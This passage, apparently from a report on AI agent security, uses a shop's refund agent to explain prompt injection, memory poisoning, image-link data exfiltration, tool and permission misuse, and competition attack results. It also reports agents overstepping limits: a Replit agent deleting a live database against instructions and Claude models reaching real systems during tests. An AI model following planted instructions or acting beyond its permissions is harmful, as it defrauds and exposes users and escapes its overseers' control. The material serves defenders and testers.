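Security teams also miss agents because many begin as small conveniences. In the Token Security survey, unknown agents most often appeared among internal scripts and automations (51%) and on language-model platforms, which include custom assistants (47%), while 40% of respondents mentioned software subscriptions with built-in automation. An employee may switch on such a feature without thinking of it as launching an agent. Check Point notes that an agent using an existing service account can look like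 normal system activity, and only 5% of its respondents had full visibility of the AI tools in use. Finding these agents mainly takes skill in keeping inventories and reading logs, so hiring people who know how to attack agents may not get the right ones tested.

A company may also have tested an agent that has since changed. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an organisation that gives its purchasing agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems to avoid delays, and reviews the agent's permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's access to alter contracts and approve payments. The review at launch may have been accurate, but it came before other agents depended on this one.

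A new model, tool or data source can make a report out of date in the same way, so the 24% of organisations that assess AI tools only once may be relying on old results. The skill gap is partly behind this explanation too, because repeating a test after every major change takes far more of a tester's time than testing once before launch.

### How to tell the causes apart

Several of these causes can affect the same agent, but they would leave different traces in records that companies already keep, such as launch approvals, invoices and old test reports.

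| Possible cause | What the records would show if it were common |
|---|---|
| Too few skilled testers | Managers request tests and wait months; agent tests take longer to book than website tests |
| Pressure to launch | Managers cancel or shorten tests as the launch date approaches, even when a tester is free |
| Losses that fall on others | Testing increases soon after a law, insurer or contract makes the company pay for losses |
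| Split responsibility | The supplier's documents leave testing to the customer, and the customer's leave it to the supplier |
| Unknown agents | Most untested agents are missing from the company's inventory |
| Changes after a test | Most agents have a test report, but it is older than their current tools or permissions |

Researchers could get clearer answers from an experiment that randomly assigned a few hundred companies to receive a month of a qualified tester's time, the same value in money for security work, or nothing. If the companies given a tester tested many more agents than the other two groups, skilled people must have been hard to obtain. If the companies given money did just as well, the main shortage was money, since they could find testers once they could pay them. If neither group tested more than the companies given nothing, the cause probably lay in deadlines, ownership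 or incentives. The researchers would have to search for unlisted agents themselves, because companies would not report agents they did not know they had.

### What more testers would change

Even if the rival causes are strong, training could still help by making tests cheaper, so the supply of skill can affect decisions that at first seem to be about incentives. The shop in the example above would not pay £12,000 for a test worth £5,000 to it, but it would buy the test if more testers entered the market and the full cost fell to £4,000. It would do so even though customers would still bear most of any loss. A good tester can also change a manager's mind by showing a copy of the agent sending money to a stranger.

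Training would help much less with unrecorded agents or fixed launch dates. It is also limited by what anyone knows how to teach. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners warn that current evaluation methods only partly reproduce real conditions, and that small changes in wording can alter their results. They consider reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible" where such gaps remain. That may be too pessimistic for a narrow question, such as whether a stranger's email can trigger a refund, because one successful attack would show that it can. It is more convincing for the broad claim that an agent is secure. Experienced testers would find more flaws than beginners, but even they could not guarantee an agent's security.

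### Careful adoption and the cost of waiting

An organisation that cannot test an agent well can still limit what the agent is able to do. This is the main advice of the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States), in guidance announced on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026). The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. They also suggest checking whether another solution would do, including dropping a process that has little value.

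The agencies recommend that organisations that go ahead give agents little access and autonomy at first, then extend both in stages. People should approve actions that are costly or hard to reverse, and the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. Regular assessments should include penetration tests and red-team exercises aimed at how agents behave. Until methods and standards mature, the agencies want organisations to prioritise resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency.

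This advice makes sense whatever the reason an agent went untested, because restricting its permissions limits the damage it can do. Applying the advice takes judgement because the guidance sets no numerical threshold. A £40 refund is a small risk, but the power to issue thousands overnight is not. The agencies also acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, so some organisations have already gone well beyond low-risk tasks.

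Delaying deployment also does harm. While the shop waits, customers get their money later, and tired employees go on making mistakes and missing frauds of their own. A fair assessment compares the agent with this existing process, which has its own risks. A slow approval procedure can also make security worse. In Check Point's survey, 42% said that employees bypass controls that slow them down, and the World Economic Forum likewise warns that too many controls create friction. A ban on agents may therefore increase the number of agents that security teams don't know about. Check Point and other vendors benefit from this argument because they sell controls that they present as compatible with rapid adoption, but the behaviour it describes is familiar in most offices.

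Delay can also deprive defenders of useful tools, although the benefits are uncertain. In a Ponemon survey, only 44% of the respondents who rated agentic AI considered it highly effective at automating manual tasks for security teams. Many organisations will lose little by waiting a few weeks, and they can keep some of the benefits in the meantime. The shop could let its agent read complaints and prepare refunds for an employee to approve while a tester attacks a copy of it. Customers would still get most of the faster service during the day, and the overnight identity could stay switched off until the tester had finished.

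## How agents and agentic workflows can be attacked

A tester attacking a copy of the shop's refund agent would probably start with the mailbox, because anyone can email it. The attacker needs no password and no flaw in the server software. If an email changed the model's tool calls, the agent would become a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its own permissions for someone who lacks them.

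### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Programmers faced a similar problem with databases decades ago. If a website pasted a visitor's text into a database command, the visitor could add their own commands. The standard fix is to send the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command.

A language model has no such separate channel. The surrounding program joins the shop's standing instructions, the employee's request and the customer's email into one sequence, and the model computes its output from all of it. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the shop's instructions priority over text that a tool returns. But this priority, which researchers call the instruction hierarchy, is a tendency learned from examples. No rule in the software enforces it, so an attacker can search for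 wording that the training did not prepare the model for. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacks from a public competition into 27 strategies. The most successful was to plant text that looked like the model's own reasoning.

The agent's job makes the separation even harder, because the shop wants it to act on some requests from outsiders, such as "my lamp is broken, please refund me". A filter that removed every request from incoming emails would therefore stop the agent from doing its job. Legitimate requests can also look the same as malicious ones. "Please pay the refund into my new account" might come from an honest customer or a thief.

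A model can also resist an attack only because the requested action looks harmful, which is of little use to the shop. For example, it may refuse to delete every file without recognising that the instruction came from the wrong source. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) separated recognising harm from recognising the wrong source by planting instructions that were harmless but irrelevant. In one scenario, a user books a tutoring session and the planted text tells the agent to record somebody's blood pressure. A fraudulent refund is more like that request than like a request for malware, because the shop's agent issues refunds all day.

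### One hostile email, from arrival to theft

Suppose a thief emails the shop to complain about a broken lamp. In a second passage, addressed to whatever software reads the email, the thief writes that the refund for another customer's order is overdue and gives their own bank account number. The thief gets the money only if every condition in this table holds.

| What happens | Condition it needs |
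|---|---|
| 1. The email starts the overnight workflow | Strangers can write to the mailbox, and no employee reads the message first |
| 2. The program adds the second passage to the conversation | No filter removes it |
| 3. The model follows the passage | On this run, the model fails to treat it as text from an outsider |
| 4. The model outputs a refund call for the other customer's order | The refund tool accepts any order number and any bank account |
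| 5. The program runs the call | Its code does not compare the order with the sender, and nobody has to approve the payment |
| 6. The payment service sends the money | The overnight identity has permission to make this refund |
| 7. The thief keeps the money | Nobody notices before the transfer is final |

Only the third condition depends on how well the model resists planted instructions. A programmer can prevent the fourth by removing the bank account from the tool's inputs, so that refunds always go back to the card used for the purchase. The thief could still trigger an unwanted refund to a stranger, which would cost the shop money without earning the thief anything.

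Combining weaker defences can give less protection than their separate success rates suggest, because they may fail on the same attacks. A filter that stops 90% of hostile emails and a model that resists 99% of them would together let one in 1,000 succeed if they failed independently. But the filter may also be a language model that learned from similar examples, which makes wording that gets past it more likely to fool the agent too.

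The seventh condition often holds because the agent's final message looks normal. Dziemian and colleagues built this into their competition. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. A passage planted in a marketing email makes the assistant mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The summary looks normal, and the user misses the deadline. Similarly, the shop's morning report would show one more refund.

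### Misuse of permitted tools

Every tool in the refund theft worked as its programmer intended. The logs would contain valid calls from a valid identity, so a monitoring system that checks for malfunctions or strange logins probably wouldn't raise an alarm.

A combination of individually harmless calls can also cause harm. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each step is routine maintenance, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. The refund agent is allowed to look up orders and reply to customers, so a stranger could try to make it look up someone else's order and include that person's home address in the reply. A program that approves each call separately would allow both calls. To prevent the leak, it needs a rule about the sequence, such as one that allows an order's details to be sent only to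 the email address on that order.

An attacker can do the same damage by repeating a small action. A £100 limit on each refund still lets an attacker trigger 500 refunds of £40 in one night, £20,000 in all, unless the nightly total is also capped.

### Code execution and weak isolation

Some agents have a much more general tool that runs commands or programs written by the model. Suppose the shop adds one so that its agent can analyse the spreadsheets that business customers attach to bulk orders. An attacker could then use a planted instruction to do anything the computer running the code can do. Engineers normally confine such code to a sandbox, an environment with restricted access to files, networks and the rest of the machine. In a well-built sandbox, the attacker gains control of only a temporary folder containing one spreadsheet. But if the sandbox can reach the internet and contains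 a password for the order database, the attacker can copy out every customer's record.

OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people control through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, shows how hard it is to make an agent both isolated and useful. It runs on the user's computer, where it can execute commands and operate a web browser. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) reviews its design and code as of February 2026. The IBM Research team behind the paper had already found ways to run its own code on the computers behind two commercial agent products.

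OpenClaw's developers had added lists of who may message the assistant and which tools it may use, and sandboxes for many of those tools. But by default the main session ran outside any sandbox, typically with all the privileges of the person who had installed it, so it could edit its own settings and source code. Eykholt and colleagues argue that malicious instructions in a file, a photo or a search result could in theory make OpenClaw switch off its own security features. On a computer where the user can act as administrator without a password, a hijacked session could also change the users' passwords and keep control of the machine.

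They inferred this attack from the design and do not report carrying it out. They call the weakness intrinsic to an agent that acts as its user, unlike a bug that can be patched, such as the one that let an attacker take over OpenClaw after a single click. "Intrinsic" may be a little strong, because the developers could put the main session in a sandbox by default. The assistant would then lose some of the access to users' computers that makes it attractive.

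Existing defences are easy to misconfigure. OpenClaw's permission lists can apply to the whole installation, an agent, a session or a tool, and complicated rules determine which list takes precedence. A user can write a valid policy that permits more than they intended, and an automated audit may not detect the problem. A tester therefore has to work out what the user wanted as well as what the settings allow.

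### Poisoned memory

A model does not retain earlier conversations by itself. Many agents therefore save notes, which the surrounding program adds to later conversations. The shop's agent might save a regular customer's preferred delivery times. If it can save notes while handling emails from strangers, an attacker may be able to plant a note by email.

Suppose a thief's email leads the agent to note that a business customer has changed its bank account. Three weeks later, the real customer returns £600 of lamps, an honest employee asks the agent to issue the refund, and the agent sends the money to the account in the note. Anyone who checks that day's conversation will find a genuine request to refund a real customer. The hostile email is three weeks back in the records, and the note may not include the source of the new account details.

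The attack works only if the agent saves text from an untrusted source, retrieves it later and relies on it without checking. One success can affect many conversations. A tester who resets the agent before every attempt, which is otherwise good practice, will never see it. It would also not show up in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, where each attack had to work within one turn of the agent, so the competition's success rates do not cover instructions that take effect weeks later.

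### Data leaving through ordinary outputs

An agent that cannot move money or run code can still leak information through its normal output, most obviously in a reply to the attacker, but also through links and images. To display an image from the internet, a browser sends the image's address to the server that hosts it. If an attacker's instructions make a model write confidential text into the address of an image on the attacker's server, the attacker can read the text in the server's log.

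Researchers at Aim Security found a flaw of this kind, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using an employee's emails and documents. The attacker sent the employee an email containing instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with the company's files. The instructions led the model to put information from those files into an image address, which the employee's browser loaded automatically. The employee did not have to click on anything, so *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a guide from the security vendor Cycode, cites EchoLeak as proof that attackers can steal data with "zero-click" attacks. Microsoft fixed the flaw in 2025 and said that it had affected no customers.

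EchoLeak is strong evidence that the attack can work against a widely used product with several layers of protection, though it does not show how often criminals use it. The attack depended on private data, text from an outsider and a way to send information out, a combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". The refund agent has all three whenever it answers an email. The shop's program could remove the image route by stripping images and links from replies, but the shop still has to reply to customers, and the text of a reply can also carry private data out.

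### Harm that needs no attacker

Agents also leak data and break things without being attacked. The shop's agent might confuse two customers called Sarah Jones and send one of them the other's address. The harm is the same as if a thief had caused it, but a tester who sends only hostile emails may never find the fault. Two ordinary emails from customers with the same name would reveal it.

In a well-known case from 2025, a software-writing agent made by the company Replit deleted a customer's live database although the customer had told it to make no changes. An agent can do more serious damage when it pursues a task on the wrong systems. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. No outsider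 had hijacked the models. Their instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

The difference affects how to read surveys. In a Cloud Security Alliance survey, 53% of organisations said an agent had exceeded its intended permissions, but they could have meant attacks, mistakes or badly written instructions. The difference also affects the remedy. Training a model to ignore planted text will not stop it from confusing two customers, whereas tighter permissions limit the damage in both cases.

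### When one step relies on another

Suppose the shop's overnight workflow has a sorting step that reads each email and passes the refund agent a record containing a category and a short summary. The thief's email leads the sorting model to write in the summary that staff have confirmed the customer's identity and new bank account. The refund agent has instructions to be suspicious of emails, but this text arrives in a record from the shop's own system, so the agent pays.

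Both parts could have passed their own tests. The sorting step could have put a tester's hostile emails in the right categories, and it had no access to money. The refund agent could have ignored instructions planted in emails sent to it directly. Neither test would have given the refund agent a record shaped by a hostile email. The fault lies in the connection between the two parts, where the text lost the label showing that it came from a stranger.

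The programmer could restrict the sorting step's output to one of five fixed categories, so that it can't pass on a sentence from the thief. The shop would lose the convenience of the summary, and the refund agent would have to read the original email and treat it as untrusted. Checking bank details against the customer's file would also work, as long as no earlier step can change the file based on an email.

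Errors spread in the same way. If the refund agent saves the false account number in the customer's file, the accounting step will book the payment as normal, and next month's refunds may go to the thief without another hostile email. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes incidents from the past year in which systems collapsed because false information from one agent spread through a whole workflow. An accidental error in the sorting step could spread in the same way. To find such failures, a tester has to run the whole workflow and follow the false information beyond the first payment.

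### Tools and servers from other suppliers

Companies usually get some of an agent's tools from other suppliers, often through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. The shop might use a courier's server to track parcels. When the agent starts, the server supplies a name and written description for each tool, and the model uses the descriptions to decide which tool to call and what information to give it.

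A tool's description becomes part of the model's input, so it can carry an attack before anyone uses the tool. A dishonest supplier could write that the tracking tool needs the customer's full payment history, and the model might supply it. The supplier could also provide an honest description when the shop approves the server and change it later. An honest courier can also pass on an attack if a sender plants instructions in a parcel's delivery notes.

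Software companies have long had to worry about malicious code in components from other suppliers. With agents, the harmful part may be a plain English sentence. The only defence that Eykholt and colleagues list for OpenClaw's add-ons, known as skills, is a scan for malicious code. Such a scan may recognise a known virus but could easily miss a paragraph telling the agent to forward the user's emails.

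In July 2025 an attacker used this route to insert a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon Q, a coding assistant that Cycode says had more than 950,000 installations. Amazon said that no customer's resources were affected. But Amazon is one of the world's largest software companies, so buying only from reputable suppliers does not remove the risk.

### The OWASP list

The best-known catalogue of these attacks is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community that publishes free security guidance. OWASP (2025) released it in December 2025 after more than a year of work, with contributions from over 100 researchers, practitioners and companies. FINOS reproduces entries from it in an AI governance framework for the finance industry. All ten risks could arise at the shop.

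| OWASP risk | How it could appear at the shop |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An email turns a complaint into a payment to a thief |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The refund tool makes 500 small payments overnight |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | A stranger benefits from the agent's administrator role |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | The parcel-tracking server changes its tool description |
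| 5. Unexpected code execution | A spreadsheet leads the agent to run an attacker's program |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | A saved note redirects a refund three weeks later |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | The refund agent accepts a forged record from the sorting step |
| 8. Cascading failures | A false account number spreads into later payments |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | An employee approves a refund because the agent's summary sounds certain |
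| 10. Rogue agents | The agent keeps acting outside its task after the original request has ended |

The categories overlap because some describe how an attack begins and others describe what follows. In *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI*, Straiker, a company that sells tests and protection for agents, describes a chain that touches four entries. A goal hijack leads to tool misuse, then to cascading failures that people miss because they trust the agent's confident output. Data theft through ordinary outputs has no entry of its own, although EchoLeak began with a hijacked goal, which does.

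The list's order reflects expert judgement and does not give the probability of each attack. Many contributors also sell security products, so they gain when buyers take the risks seriously. The list is most useful to testers for checking omissions. If a plan for testing the refund agent omits memory, the tester should be able to explain why, perhaps because the agent saves no notes.

### What the public competitions found

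In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan held what was then the largest public competition in attacking AI agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to make agents break their rules. The agents used 22 models in 44 simulated settings, including finance, healthcare and customer support. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to break its rules in every setting.

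Indirect prompt injection succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat. The difference was widest for forbidden actions such as illicit payments, at 36.8% against 4.2%. The shop is exposed to indirect injection because its agent reads strangers' emails and takes actions. But participants could choose which attacks to try, so some of the difference may come from who used each method and where.

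Gray Swan ran a successor devoted to indirect attacks, with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that reached the attacker's goal, ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The two competitions' success rates for indirect attacks, 27.1% in the first and less than a third of that in the second, cannot be used to measure progress. The first competition calculated its percentages per session, and the second per attempt. If we divide successes by attempts in both, we get about 3.4% for the first, including direct attacks, and 3.2% for the second. The second competition was also harder to win, since most attacks had to leave no trace in the agent's final answer, and the models and scenarios were different.

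Even a 0.5% success rate may be too high if attackers can easily try again. If each email had an independent 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sent 200 would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In practice, the attempts are not independent. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13 of 37 scenarios, despite about 12,000 attempts in all. An attacker might therefore send thousands of emails to a well-designed agent without success, but succeed repeatedly against a weak one.

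Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. The participants could see the conversation so far and knew which tool call they had to cause, whereas a real thief would have to guess how the shop's refund tool works. But a thief could learn a lot by placing small orders and studying the replies.

Attacks also carried over from one model to another. When the researchers tried the 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 against the other models, 44% to 81% succeeded, depending on the model. One template, which presented the conversation as a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker can therefore develop an attack on one company's agent and reuse it elsewhere. Switching models after an attack may not help much unless the new model is much more robust.

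### How current models fare

Models have become much better at resisting known attacks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the competition up to August 2026. By the autumn, according to Kurakin and colleagues, less than 1% of the attacks carried over from the competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, that result would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. In a more general Gray Swan test, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

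New attacks succeed much more often than old ones. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind used AI models as attackers in 100 scenarios and let them learn from up to 320 attempts at each. The strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, eventually succeeded in 34 scenarios against itself and in 90 against the smaller Gemini 3.8 Flash. It succeeded in 99 against Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash, which anyone can download.

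Those numbers probably overstate the danger to a finished product. The planted instructions were harmless, so the models were less likely to refuse them, and the researchers had turned off the protections that Google puts around its Gemini models. In a separate trial with those protections on, a different attacker succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios against Gemini 3.6 Flash, with at most 25 attempts at each. The attacker's strength made a large difference. Within 150 attempts, Gemini 3.8 Flash never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, while Gemini 4 Argon succeeded against a copy of itself in 13 of 100 scenarios. A model that passes a test today may therefore fail the same test against next year's attackers.

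Other tests also find that attacks get through. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark covering several families of models, an AI judge counted 19.6% of attacked runs as compromised, while automatic checks counted 15.4%, so the measured success rate depends partly on how success is judged. In OpenAI's own tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, direct attacks from its automated attacker succeeded 0.05% of the time and indirect ones 3.77%, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The Decoder notes that OpenAI has conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

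The same model can also resist attacks in one setting and be vulnerable in another. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. A shop that wants the model to operate a web browser therefore can't judge its safety from the coding result.

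An upgrade can make one route into an agent safer and another more dangerous. Claude Opus 5.5 matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). But it became more likely to follow malicious instructions in text that users paste into the conversation, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5 Prompt Injection* (2026). At the shop, an employee could create this risk by copying a customer's email into the chat during the day. A tester who sent hostile emails only through the mailbox would miss it.

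## How cloud identities give agents power and how that power is misused

When a thief deceives the shop's refund agent, the model produces only text. The money moves because the agent's program attaches a token to the refund request and the payment service accepts that token. To find out how much damage a deceived agent can do, a tester has to follow the token from the service that issues it to every system that accepts it.

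### How an agent gets a token and uses it

Suppose the overnight agent runs on a computer the shop rents from a cloud platform. Nobody has to write a password into the agent's code, because the platform can identify the computer making each request.

1. An administrator attaches a cloud identity to the computer and gives that identity a role.
2. When the agent's program starts, it requests a token from the metadata service, an address that only programs on that computer can reach.
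3. The platform issues the token, a short piece of signed text. It contains the name of the identity, the service the token is for, the kinds of action it covers (its scopes) and an expiry time, often about an hour away.
4. The model outputs a tool call for order 4417. The program sends the request to the order database with the token attached, so the model never needs to see the token.
5. The database checks the signature, the expiry time and the scopes, then checks whether the identity's role allows it to read the order.
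6. The database returns the order and records the identity in its log.
7. Shortly before the token expires, the program requests another.

None of these checks covers the reason for the request.

Scopes and roles are separate limits, and a request has to satisfy both. *Double Agents*, by the security vendor Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, gives an example from Agent Engine, a Google service for running agents. The tokens' scopes included Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, and customers could not edit those scopes. But by default the agent's identity had no permission to use those services, so the token could not open anyone's mailbox. The identity did have permission to read every file the customer kept in cloud storage in the same project.

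To demonstrate this, the team built an agent with a tool that fetched the agent's own token and printed it in the reply. They could then use the token without the agent to access the customer's files and private software packages belonging to Google. The experiment shows that any code running beside the agent, including code in a tool from another supplier, could obtain the token. It does not show that a stranger could steal the token by email, because the team wrote the malicious tool themselves. Google has since changed the deployment process and its documentation. It recommends that customers replace the default identity with one of their own that has only the permissions the agent needs.

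Short-lived tokens, such as those that expire after an hour, limit how long an attacker can use a stolen copy. But an attacker who still controls the agent's program can request a new token whenever the old one expires, so expiry does little against a hijacked agent.

### Three ways to give an agent access

The quickest option is a shared service account, a non-human identity that several programs use. The shop could let the refund agent use the account that already runs its website and stock reports. That account would need the permissions of all three programs, so the refund agent would get permissions it doesn't need. After a theft, the log would show all three programs' actions under the same name, and switching off the account would also take down the website.

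Giving the agent its own identity avoids both problems. An administrator can read that identity's permissions, find its actions in the log and disable it without disabling any other identity. But the identity's role has to cover every customer the agent might serve, even though each task concerns only one or two.

The employee usually delegates access through OAuth, a standard that lets a program get limited access to a user's data without learning the user's password. A consent screen lists the requested permissions, and the employee approves them. The sign-in service then issues a short-lived access token and often a refresh token, which the program can exchange for new access tokens over weeks or months. The employee doesn't see the consent screen again during that time, and may not have read it closely the first time.

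The agent still has to call several services, and its program could forward the employee's token to each one. The payment service couldn't then tell the agent from the employee. The agent could also use the employee's unrelated permissions, such as approving a colleague's holiday. Token exchange is safer. The program presents the employee's token with proof of its own identity, and receives a new token for one service that has fewer permissions and names both the employee and the agent. *Enterprise AI identity and access architecture*, an article by the consultancy Infosys, recommends this kind of architecture. It points out that one agent may act for several people in a single task and pass work to other agents. Each exchange should therefore remove permissions that the next agent doesn't need.

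Some people give AI tools their passwords instead. For *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), Okta, which sells identity services, commissioned a survey of 492 office workers in seven countries who had recently used AI at work. In the previous six months, 16% had shared login credentials or passwords with an AI tool. The figure covers chatbots as well as agents, so some of these tools could not have used the credentials.

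| Arrangement | Permissions the agent can use | Identity in the log | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared service account | Those of every program on the account | The shared account | Nobody can trace or disable the agent separately |
| Identity of its own | Those in the agent's role | The agent | The role must cover every possible task |
| Delegation from a user | Those the user passes on | Agent and user, if the token names both | It needs a user, and some users are very powerful |

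### The confused deputy

Giving an agent its own broad role creates a problem much older than language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the computer can run, and name a file where it should write debugging notes. The operators had given the compiler permission to write files in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. One customer, who had no permission to change the billing file, named it as the place for the notes, and the compiler used its own permission to write over the bills.

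The compiler's code was correct when its programmers wrote it. Hardy traces the fault to when the operators added the extra permission. From then on, the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company, but it could not specify which to use for a particular file. The refund agent has the same problem when it uses its own role to help an employee. The employee makes the request, a stranger's email may supply the order number, and the agent's role gives access to the record.

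A list of forbidden files would have been hard to maintain, because the directory held other sensitive files and somebody would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Tymshare instead gave programs a way to declare which authority they were using. This would have protected the bills, but some programs turned out to need more than two authorities. If an AI agent's model chooses which authority to use, an attacker can try to influence the choice through an email, which was not a risk with the compiler. The code around the model therefore has to make the choice.

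Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a reference that identifies a resource and also carries permission to use it. The operators would have given the compiler a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would have supplied one for the notes. The billing file's name alone would not have given access to it. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), from a company that sells code-scanning tools, proposes capabilities for agents too. At the shop, ordinary code could give the agent a reference to order 4417, and the refund tool could accept only such references. A planted instruction to refund another order would then fail even if it fooled the model. The shop would lose some flexibility, because the agent could no longer look up a related order by itself.

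### 50,000 records or 400

Systems that use ordinary permission lists can apply a simpler limit. Let R be the set of customer records that the agent's role can read, and let U be the set that the employee may read. The shop has 50,000 customers, all of them in R, while the employee looks after 400. If the order database checks only the agent's role, a deceived agent can reach all 50,000 records. If the database requires both the agent and the employee to have permission, the agent can reach only the records that are in both sets, written R ∩ U. This overlap cannot be larger than the smaller set:

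|R ∩ U| ≤ min(|R|, |U|) = min(50,000, 400) = 400

The number of exposed records falls by at least 99.2%. It would fall further if R left out some of the employee's customers. For example, if the agent's role excluded 100 of the 400 because they were in legal disputes with the shop, a deceived agent could reach only the other 300.

The database, or ordinary code in front of it, has to enforce this limit, because an attacker can try to override an instruction telling the model to look up only the employee's customers. Even a properly enforced limit leaves 400 customers exposed per employee. If a poisoned memory affected the sessions of 125 employees with 400 different customers each, the attacker could still reach all 50,000 records.

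The limit also depends on who is using the agent.

| Situation | What limits the agent | Records a deceived agent can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Daytime, ordinary employee | R ∩ U | At most 400 |
| Daytime, administrator who may read everything | R ∩ U, which equals R | 50,000 |
| Overnight, no user | R alone | 50,000 |
| Overnight, access tied to the sender of each email | One customer per email | 60, for emails from 60 customers |

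Overnight no employee is present, so there is no U, and a programmer has to decide what the database should do when the user field is empty. If it treats a missing user as someone with no permissions, the overlap is empty and the agent can't issue any refunds. If it skips the check, the agent can reach everything in R. The shop could save an employee's refresh token and use it at night, but this would create a long-lived token worth stealing. The agent also couldn't refund customers outside that employee's 400, and the log would attribute its actions to an employee who wasn't working.

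The customer who wrote the email is a better substitute for the missing employee. Ordinary code can match each email to a customer and let the agent read only that customer's record while it handles the email. But the match has to identify the real sender, and senders can forge the address on an email. A complaint form behind a customer login would be more reliable than an open mailbox.

When the user is an administrator, the database performs the check correctly, but the check blocks nothing because administrators may read every record. The shop could require administrators to use an ordinary support account when using the agent. It could also reduce R. If the agent's role covered only the 1,500 customers with a delivery in the past 30 days, a deceived agent could reach at most 1,500 records, regardless of who was using it or when.

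### How small permissions combine

These calculations assume that the agent can use only the permissions on its own list. But an attacker may be able to use one permission to obtain another, and then a third, in a chain called a permission path.

Unit 42 found one in AgentCore, the service for running agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS). A starter toolkit for AgentCore could automatically create the role under which an agent ran. An attacker who took over one agent with such a role could follow three steps to another agent's memory:

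1. The role allowed the agent to download the packaged software of any other agent in the same AWS account.
2. That package could contain the identifier of the other agent's memory.
3. With the identifier, the attacker could read or change the memory, because the role covered every agent's memory in the account.

Each permission has a legitimate use, since an agent needs its own software package and its own memory, but the role wrongly covered every agent's. At the shop, an attacker who took over a parcel-tracking agent could plant a false bank account number in the refund agent's memory, even though the tracking agent has no access to money and a reviewer would find nothing about refunds in its permissions.

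The toolkit's role also let an agent run code in any of the account's code interpreters. An interpreter has its own role, so the agent could act with permissions that the toolkit's role did not list. The agent could also start any other agent, including one with more power.

Unit 42 demonstrated the path from an agent it already controlled, and did not show that criminals had used that path. AWS responded that the automatic roles "should never be used in a production system" and added a warning to its documentation. That's a reasonable defence of a tool meant for quick trials, but an engineer in a hurry may go into production with the automatic role because it already works. The toolkit also lets customers specify an existing role, according to AWS's guide *Runtime Permissions*, which now refers them to a newer tool. A tester would still need to review the permissions of any role the newer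 tool creates.

Permission paths can also start from a person's account. Shparaga and Hasson (2026) report in *Double Agent* that default settings in Google's Vertex AI, the platform that includes Agent Engine, let users with few permissions take on the roles of more powerful Google-managed identities.

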